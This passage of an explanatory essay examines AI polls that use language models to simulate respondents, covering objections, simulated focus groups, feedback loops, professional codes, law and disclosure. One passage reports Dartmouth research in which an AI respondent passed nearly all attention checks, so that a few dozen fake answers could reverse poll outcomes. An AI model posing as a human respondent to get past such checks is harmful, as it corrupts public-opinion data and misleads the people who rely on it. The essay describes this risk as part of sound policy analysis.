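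Local detail might be valuable to voters. In a hypothetical race, a voter prefers candidate C, would accept B and dislikes A. She can learn little about her own district from national figures, but if a local estimate puts A at 42%, B at 38% and C at 20%, she has reason to think that switching to B could help defeat A.

Voters already vote tactically using poor information, and a better estimate of each candidate's support might keep them from abandoning one who could have won, though some people consider tactical voting troublesome in itself. The objection that polls interfere with independent judgment applies equally to ordinary polls, and voters who learn what others think can still disagree with them.

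The risk of manipulation is harder to dismiss. Someone could bias a prediction to make a candidate look hopeless, and voters might then desert that candidate. People can fake ordinary polls too, but independent surveys help expose the fakes. That protection would weaken if AI polls replaced those surveys.

The privacy objection is that collecting, storing and publishing detailed data about voting preferences could cause harm. Publishing only group estimates would help, but very detailed estimates can still expose individuals. If a model correctly predicts that 98% of a small group will vote for one candidate, the prediction largely reveals the vote of a member who never told anyone. Greater accuracy makes this worse and weakens people's ability to refuse, which also matters to the participation argument.

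Another argument is that people lose something when nobody asks them, and answering the four objections would not address it. This argument is weaker for elections, because everyone the AI poll simulates can still vote. But most policy questions never reach a ballot. If an AI poll replaces a survey about a zoning rule, residents may have no later chance to contradict it.

### People whom surveys miss

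In *Using AI for Political Polling*, Berger, Gong, Sanders and Schneier see little reason to be more uneasy about AI polls than about current ones, because pollsters already estimate the views of the many people who never answer.

Silver Bulletin answers that weighting adjusts new data, while an AI poll collects none. This difference matters a great deal while AI polls are inaccurate. If they were perfectly accurate, the lack of new data would not make the estimate worse, and the remaining difference would be that some members of the public speak for themselves in a conventional poll.

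But the people who answer surveys aren't a fair cross-section of the public. If people with two jobs rarely respond, and their views differ from those of otherwise similar people who do, even a weighted survey will misstate their views. An accurate simulation would include them. This thought experiment assumes such accuracy, although AI polls currently make some of their largest errors on groups that people hope they will represent better. Even with an accurate simulation, there would still be a conflict between counting everyone's opinion and hearing from a small number of people directly.

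Some researchers want AI to help people take part, not simulate them without their involvement. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* explores digital twins as assistants that would let each voter participate in more decisions. *Generative AI voting* describes voting assistants as a likely development but doesn't advocate using AI in place of people who choose to abstain. It argues that AI can't replicate a decision shaped by a person's background and life experience.

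Schneier and Sanders, who wrote *Using AI for Political Polling* with two others, have since developed the inclusion argument in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025). They imagine an AI that learns one person's political preferences and acts for that person. It could guess their view on a new policy question and ask them to confirm or correct it. It could also ask whenever it wasn't confident. Less affluent people tend to participate less, so equal access to such proxies could give them a more equal say. Proxies could even represent children and future generations, though the argument is much weaker for future generations because nobody can interview them.

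But Schneier and Sanders also give one of the best statements of the opposing view. People form their political preferences through education, discussion and debate, they write, so an AI can't simply discover those preferences in people's heads. If AI proxies did the debating, they warn, people could lose the ability to govern themselves, and the long-term results could be worse even if policy improved at first. This warning is about AI that acts and perhaps votes for people, which goes well beyond an AI poll. Answering a survey also involves little education or debate, so people would lose less if AI replaced it.

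Gong and colleagues point out that cheap AI polls could help officials, candidates and local governments that can't afford surveys. For now, though, these polls are imperfect. *Using AI for Political Polling* acknowledges that they may be good enough to track trends or compare groups, but that a town council candidate may care a lot about small local differences.

If AI polls were accurate, that difficulty would disappear. A council that had never been able to afford a survey could use an AI poll without depriving anyone of a say. The participation argument would apply only if the AI poll replaced a survey, a public meeting or some other way of hearing from residents.

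### When parties may use simulated focus groups

Novelli and colleagues argue that political parties should not use simulated voters to learn how people make sense of politics, no matter how realistic the simulation is or how little is at stake. In a real focus group, people try out arguments, adopt or reject one another's language, and work out together what counts as common sense.

Novelli and colleagues allow simulations for narrower tasks, such as comparing slogans or testing whether a message might still work after a scandal. How much contact with real people a party then needs depends on how serious a mistake would be.

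| What is at stake | Examples | What the party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Generating ideas, making a rough shortlist | Invented personas can be enough |
| Real choices, but limited and fairly reversible | Scheduling, drafting answers to common questions | Personas based on data about voters, with some checking by real people |
| Costly errors that could spread widely | Paid advertising, voter targeting | Simulations calibrated with real people, then tests on real people before launch |

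They illustrate the rules with an imaginary party choosing among three messages for swing voters. The simulated voters find message A the most engaging and show little interest in C. The party then runs three focus groups with real people, who respond most strongly to B and doubt A for reasons that had not come up in the simulation. The party picks B instead of A, which it would have chosen from the simulation alone. It then uses simulated voters to look for ways an opponent might attack B, and tests the revised version on another human group before buying advertisements.

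The example illustrates the rules but isn't evidence that they work. It is also stricter than the rules, because the messages go to three human focus groups at a level of risk where a well-grounded simulation with some human checking should have been enough.

Most of the reasons for these limits concern accuracy. Language models tend to be agreeable, which can create an artificial consensus, and they tend to drift from their assigned personas. In one study that Novelli and colleagues cite, simulated debaters from opposing political camps still conformed to the model's default social norms. Better models might overcome these faults, so the absolute ban on simulating how voters make sense of politics would need another justification.

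One possible harm is that campaigns lose their skill at interpreting voters. If simulations take hours and focus groups take weeks, campaigns under pressure will keep choosing simulations, and their staff will get less practice at telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm. To the objection that people said similar things about calculators and GPS, Novelli and colleagues reply that interpreting voters takes sustained practice, and a party can't rebuild the skill in the middle of an electoral crisis. Keeping experienced researchers on the payroll won't help if nobody consults them. Novelli and colleagues concede that a party with no tradition of such research might gain from having any evidence at all.

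This argument would still apply if simulations were accurate, but less strongly, because the party would need the skill less. It is also based on older research about automation in general, not on observations of parties that have used simulated voters.

Novelli and colleagues would also ban some uses, however well the simulation worked. They say a party shouldn't simulate a rival's supporters to design attacks, or use simulated groups to refine disinformation or messages meant to keep people from voting. It should also never present simulated findings to outsiders as authentic public opinion.

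### Feedback on opinion and on later models

A published poll may influence the opinions it reports. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, told Karpas that she worries about leaders using AI to learn what the public thinks and then reflecting it back to the public, which would put something artificial at the core of public debate.

Suppose real support for a proposal is 50%, an AI poll keeps reporting 58%, and each publication moves real support a tenth of the remaining way toward the reported figure. Support would rise to 50.8% after one publication and to about 55% after ten. A survey would then show the AI poll to be only 3 points off, so the poll would look more accurate partly because it had changed people's minds. If people instead reacted against the apparent majority, the gap would grow.

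These numbers are invented, and Stromer-Galley describes a concern rather than a measured effect. The maternal health poll shows that simulated results can reach the news, but not that they changed anyone's opinion. The best reply to the concern is that ordinary polls can influence people too, and that human focus groups, as Stromer-Galley points out, never captured public opinion perfectly. A perfectly accurate AI poll would have no more influence of this kind than an equally accurate survey, so the risk comes mainly from repeated errors that no survey corrects.

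Simulated answers could also end up in the data used to train later models. Suppose each new model makes an error of b points of its own and inherits a fraction a of the previous model's error, always in the same direction. After many generations, the error approaches

b / (1 − a).

If b is 6 points, the error settles at 7.5 points when a is 0.2 and at 12 points when a is 0.5. A few simulated polls in the training data would do limited harm, but the errors could become very large if AI polls replaced most of the surveys that models learn from. In *AI is coming for polling, too*, the polling firm GQR warns that AI polls may already draw on other companies' survey results. GQR has a commercial interest in saying so, but AI polling companies could indeed drive out the surveys on which their own accuracy depends.

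Simulated answers can also get into surveys of real people. Digital Watch's *Poll manipulation by AI threatens democratic accuracy, according to a new study* reports on Dartmouth research in which an AI respondent passed nearly all attention tests. In several major polls before the 2024 election, adding a few dozen such responses would have reversed the predicted outcome. For example, if a candidate leads by 510 to 490 in a poll of 1,000 people, 21 fake answers for the other candidate would reverse the lead.

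The Dartmouth research makes a convincing case that this could happen, but it doesn't show how much simulated data has been used to train later models. Developers can leave clearly labeled AI polls out of training data, and fraud is a much smaller problem in surveys that recruit people at random. Unlabeled AI results and bot answers in opt-in surveys would be harder to remove. They would also make AI polls harder to check, because some of the supposedly human answers the polls are compared with might come from AI.

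### Citing a simulation instead of consulting people

An official who has already made a decision could use an AI poll to claim public support for it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, see AI as a possible tool for exploring what a group wants and finding agreement. But they warn against using it to make binding decisions or to justify political outcomes after the fact.

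The evidence for this risk comes mostly from older methods. Novelli and colleagues cite research on Britain's Labour Party as an example of how party insiders may selectively use or leak focus group findings to help their own faction. Simulations would make such selective use easier because they cost little to rerun. There is no documented case of a government using an AI poll to avoid consulting the people affected by a policy.

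A defender of AI polls could point out that officials can already choose a survey that favors their position or ignore a consultation. Cheap simulations would also let opponents run their own and challenge the official one.

That reply works better for estimates of opinion than for consultation. Respondents to a consultation can also give officials new information, such as which street floods when a developer paves over a field. An AI poll could correctly predict that 58% of residents oppose the development without revealing the flood risk that should stop it.

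Officials might even prefer the simulation. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* describes a study in which people rated real responses from the BBC debate program *Question Time* and a language model's imitations of them. They rated the imitations higher on all three qualities. Most participants had doubted that AI could contribute anything valuable to public debate, though they supported its use if it was open and they knew how the system had been developed. Officials might therefore find a simulated objection easier to read than a resident's letter, even if only the letter mentions a local problem such as a flood.

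AI can also make consultation easier without replacing the people consulted, as with the British government's tool for sorting responses. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) discusses using language models to summarize what people submit. A summary could leave out something important, but it could be checked against the original submissions, and the people who wrote them could complain.

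### Information or voice

Ben Warner of Electric Twin told Silver Bulletin that polls and simulations are different tools, and that people shouldn't expect one to do what the other does. The pollster Natalie Jackson told the same newsletter that simulated samples should be kept out of politics because pollsters are trying to "represent the voice of the people". Both could be right, since a simulation might be suitable for testing a campaign's leaflets but not for representing residents' views on a city's budget.

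If a poll is only a source of information, the choice between an AI poll and a survey depends on accuracy, cost and privacy. On that view, if the AI poll were equally accurate, paying for interviews would waste public money, and relying on interviews could be unfair to people who never answer them. But if a poll is also a way for the public to be heard, it matters who gave the answers. Two council members could accept an AI poll's finding that 58% of residents oppose a zoning rule and still disagree about whether the council had consulted anyone.

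## What rules apply to AI polls, and what should their makers disclose?

Residents can object to being represented by a simulation only if they know one was used. Whether they find out depends mostly on the professional codes of pollsters and market researchers. Several of these codes now cover AI polls, but a company can avoid the obligations by not joining the organizations that enforce them.

### Professional codes

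The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has some of the most detailed rules. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which AAPOR's members amended in June, defines respondents as human beings and tells researchers not to use words such as "poll" and "survey" for data created through AI, so even the term "AI poll" would break its rules.

A researcher who publishes simulated results must state that AI generated the sample, describe how, and report the number of human responses. If the sample mixes real and simulated people, the researcher must say clearly that some participants weren't human. The researcher must also explain how people checked the AI's output, and put all this where readers can find it without following a series of links.

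The AAPOR code doesn't explicitly require researchers to disclose the name or version of the model. It does require them to disclose their instructions to chatbots, which might include the prompts behind an AI poll, but that clause is about questionnaires and interviews, so a company could argue that it doesn't apply. The task force report by Rothschild and colleagues, which proposed the new AI disclosures, encourages researchers to publish the model, version, prompts and settings but doesn't require them to.

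A bigger gap is that neither document requires a figure for past errors. The task force's example statement, for a simulation with 500 synthetic responses, says that researchers reviewed the model's specifications and output, and links to earlier validation work. A company could copy this statement without telling readers whether to expect an error of 2 points or 20. The statement warns that "a margin of error cannot be produced from synthetic responses", but it opens with the number 500, which readers may mistake for a sample size, even though the same report recommends against counting AI instances.

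The international code of ICC/ESOMAR (2025), published by the International Chamber of Commerce and a global association of researchers, gives clients responsibilities too. Researchers must tell a client when they use synthetic data or personas, and how far humans oversee the work. When the results come out, both the researcher and the client must disclose whether AI or synthetic data played a "significant role". This covers any poll that interviewed nobody, though a pollster who added a few simulated people to a survey could argue that their role was not significant.

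In Britain, the Market Research Society's *Guidance on Using AI and Related Technologies* (2023) concentrates on what clients need to know. Researchers must get a client's consent before creating synthetic data, keep records of how they generated it, including prompts, and identify which results came from AI. The guidance also advises against using AI data when its origin is in doubt. A strict reading of this advice would rule out many AI polls, because outsiders usually can't trace a language model's answer to its sources.

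Melanie Courtright, a member of the standards committee of the Insights Association, the trade body for American market researchers, gives similar advice in *Code in Action*. She writes that reports should make clear whether findings come from people, synthetic participants or both, and that researchers shouldn't present synthetic data as equivalent to human answers without appropriate validation.

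The disclosure rules for British political polls don't mention AI. The British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires members to report the dates of interviewing, the method of obtaining interviews and the size of the sample. An honest pollster who used AI to simulate responses would have to report that there were no interviews, but the rules don't specify how to label such a poll. According to the council's *Minutes of the Annual General Meeting 2025*, one member asked for AI to be considered in any redraft of the rules. A year earlier, the council had decided that focus groups weren't polling and so fell outside its remit. If it reached the same conclusion about simulations, its members could publish them without following its disclosure rules.

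Companies can also seek certification under ISO 20252, an international standard for market, opinion and social research. The 2026 edition adds requirements for AI policies and monitoring, according to the Insights Association's *CIRQ Welcomes Newly Revised ISO 20252:2026 Standard*. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the text from €257.60, so few readers of a certified company's poll will know what the standard requires.

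### Who has to follow the codes

AAPOR expects all opinion researchers to follow its code, but only its members pledge to do so. The British guidance applies to the Market Research Society's members and company partners. The ICC/ESOMAR code is meant to cover everyone involved in research, but a professional association has little power over a technology company that never joined it.

The consequences of breaking these rules are often unclear. AAPOR can open a formal investigation, but its code lists no penalties. Under the ICC/ESOMAR code, researchers must cooperate with disciplinary investigations, and correcting a breach doesn't excuse it. Research World's *World Standards Day 2025* (2025) describes the disciplinary process as independent. The MRS guidance describes its "must" rules as obligations under the society's code of conduct but doesn't set out a procedure for handling breaches.

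The British Polling Council has little money for enforcement. It had just over £28,000 in the bank at the start of 2025. In the previous year it had upheld one complaint, about late data, but took no further action because the pollster had already published them. The council can still get results by writing a letter. When a government minister quoted one finding from a member's survey in 2021, the council's president wrote to the department, which then released the other results that the rules required.

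### News organizations and research centers

Newsrooms can refuse to report a poll, no matter who made it. CNN (2019) announced that it would cover only pollsters willing to disclose their methods, and wrote 16 questions for them to answer. In *ABC News' polling methodology and standards*, Langer (2025) says that ABC News checks a survey's disclosure, validity and reliability before using it. The AP Stylebook advice in the American Press Institute's *How to report on polls and surveys* is to examine a poll's methods and origins, and not to treat a poll as news just because it exists.

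A reporter who followed any of these standards would soon have learned that no people had answered the maternal health poll Axios reported in March 2026. But the standards are internal, so each outlet decides what to do when its reporters break them.

Research centers set their own policies too. *How Pew Research Center is, and is not, using AI* (Deane, 2026) says that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion. Pew does use AI for tasks such as sorting written answers into categories, and it promises to describe any meaningful use in its methodology sections. NORC's *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* also argues that human data are needed, but it doesn't set a rule. Gallup is more open to the method and is testing simulated responses with the AI company Simile to see where they predict people's answers well and where they don't.

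### The law

Polling laws often assume that a pollster has questioned someone. France's 1977 law on opinion polls, as amended in 2016, defines a poll as a statistical inquiry that measures a population's opinions by questioning a sample. The definition applies whatever the publisher calls the poll. But a simulation questions nobody, so on a plain reading the law doesn't cover it.

The Canada Elections Act is less clear because it doesn't specify whether an "opinion survey" needs human respondents. During a campaign, the first person to publish an election survey must state how many people the pollster contacted, which for an AI poll would be zero. If the survey doesn't use recognized statistical methods, the publisher must say so.

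British law bans publishing a forecast before voting ends if it relies, or might reasonably appear to rely, on what people said after they voted. A clearly labeled AI forecast should therefore be legal on election day, but an unlabeled one that looks like an exit poll might not be.

The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it to influence an election or how people vote. It exempts systems whose output people don't encounter directly, such as tools for organizing a campaign, so a private AI poll that helps a party plan its schedule would probably be exempt. A published poll reaches voters, but its maker could say its purpose was to estimate opinion, not to influence it. A tool that used simulated voters to write persuasive messages and then sent those messages to real voters would be much more likely to count as high-risk.

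The Act also requires publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An article that a journalist wrote about simulated percentages would probably need no label under this rule. MRS points out that the Act can apply to companies outside Europe when people in the EU use an AI system's output.

The United States has no general federal law requiring publishers to disclose how a poll was done. Federal law does prohibit deceptive business practices, so a company that sold simulated answers as interviews could face legal action. But that does little to protect readers when the company tells its client that the answers were simulated and the client or a newspaper leaves that out.

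### What readers need to know

Readers first need a label next to the results, such as "We interviewed nobody. A language model generated these answers." Describing the pollster as an AI company isn't enough, because such companies can also interview people.

They also need the model's name and version, the date its training data end, the date of the simulation, and any news the pollster added to the prompts. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the training data or prompts could have covered a recent event or included the results of a similar survey.

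The prompts and the source of the personas show what the pollster assumed about the public, such as how many people would be undecided.

The pollster should also report how many models, prompts and other variations it tried, and the range of results. The British Polling Council has a similar rule for private polls. If a client publishes some results and unpublished findings cast doubt on them, the polling company must release those findings too. An AI pollster that tried ten prompts and published only the most favorable result would be hiding the same kind of evidence.

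The most important disclosure is how large the same system's errors were on similar questions that were not used to build it. The pollster should choose those questions before seeing the results and report the average error, the largest errors and the errors for subgroups. For the system that Morris and colleagues tested in June 2026, a short disclosure could read: "On 16 questions, our overall percentages differed from a survey's by 6.6 points on average. Among Democrats, the average difference was 13.8 points."

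Some pollsters may also predict the error of a new poll. They should give separate predictions for average sentiment, spread and subgroups, since Gong and colleagues' predictor was much better at estimating errors in spread than in average sentiment. Each type of prediction also needs its own track record. Suppose a company sets limits meant to contain 90% of its errors, and 2 of its first 20 polls fall outside them. That matches the promised 10% failure rate, but with so few polls, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. With 20 failures in 200 polls, the range would narrow to about 6% to 15%.

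The British Polling Council shows how to express such a record in plain language. Its members must tell readers of voting polls that, judging by recent general elections, there is a 9 in 10 chance that a party's true support is within 4 points of the estimate. An AI pollster could publish a similar sentence but would have to base it on its own record, because the 4-point figure comes from polls of real people.

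### What the maternal health poll left out

Heartland Forward's press release for its maternal health poll, which Aaru simulated, shows how much can be missing even when the publisher mentions AI.

| What readers need | What the press release provided |
|---|---|
| A label next to the results | A note near the end |
| Model, version and training date | No explanation of the model |
| Prompts | No explanation of how the model was instructed |
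| Source of the personas | Types of groups, such as race and insurance, but not how Aaru built the personas |
| Number of variations tried | Nothing |
| Errors on similar questions | A claim that the method isn't subject to bias |
| Separate errors for subgroups | Nothing |

The missing error record matters most for narrow results, such as the 52.6% of synthetic respondents who trusted physicians.

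The sentence that reported the result could have included a label: "In a computer simulation in which no people were interviewed, 52.6% of synthetic respondents trusted physicians." Any reporter who copied the sentence would then have copied the warning too.

### Objections to disclosure

Companies may reasonably object that their prompts and personas are trade secrets. Rothschild and colleagues accept a general description when a researcher can't share the exact prompts. But a company can disclose that it interviewed nobody, how many variations it tried and how large its past errors were without revealing its method. It could also let an independent tester submit new questions and compare the answers with survey results. The ICC/ESOMAR code already lets clients arrange independent checks of data quality under confidentiality agreements.

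Secrecy makes an error record harder to trust, because outsiders can't see whether the company changed the system after the test. A tester could address this by keeping a confidential copy of the prompts and settings.

Cost is a weak reason to skip most of the disclosures on the list, because they should take little time. Rothschild and colleagues expect the required ones to take a few sentences, and AAPOR is developing an online form for the full checklist that should take only minutes. An error record costs more because it requires interviews. At Verasight's price of about $4.50 per interview, a comparison survey of 1,000 people would cost about $4,500. That is too much for a town council that wanted an AI poll for a few dollars, but a company could spread the cost over many clients. If nobody has tested the system on local questions, the council can disclose that without paying for a survey.

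Labels disappear once a number starts to circulate, as happened with the maternal health figures, and this is the hardest objection to labeling to answer. Labels also don't help when a pollster lies. According to AAPOR (2026), at least one news outlet and some poll aggregators, as well as the mayor of Los Angeles, shared the polls that Median Strategies invented.

Disclosure can still help the people who decide whether to circulate a poll's results. For example, the aggregator 50+1 cited the Public Sentiment Institute's published methodology when explaining its decision to exclude AI polls. Few ordinary readers would have looked at that methodology, but they benefit if an aggregator does.

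AAPOR requires its members to correct factual misrepresentations of their data, including those made by clients, in a public forum as similar as possible to the original one. If a client told a newspaper that "a majority of people" gave a certain answer, without saying that the answers were simulated, the member would have to seek a correction in that newspaper, not just add a note to its own website.
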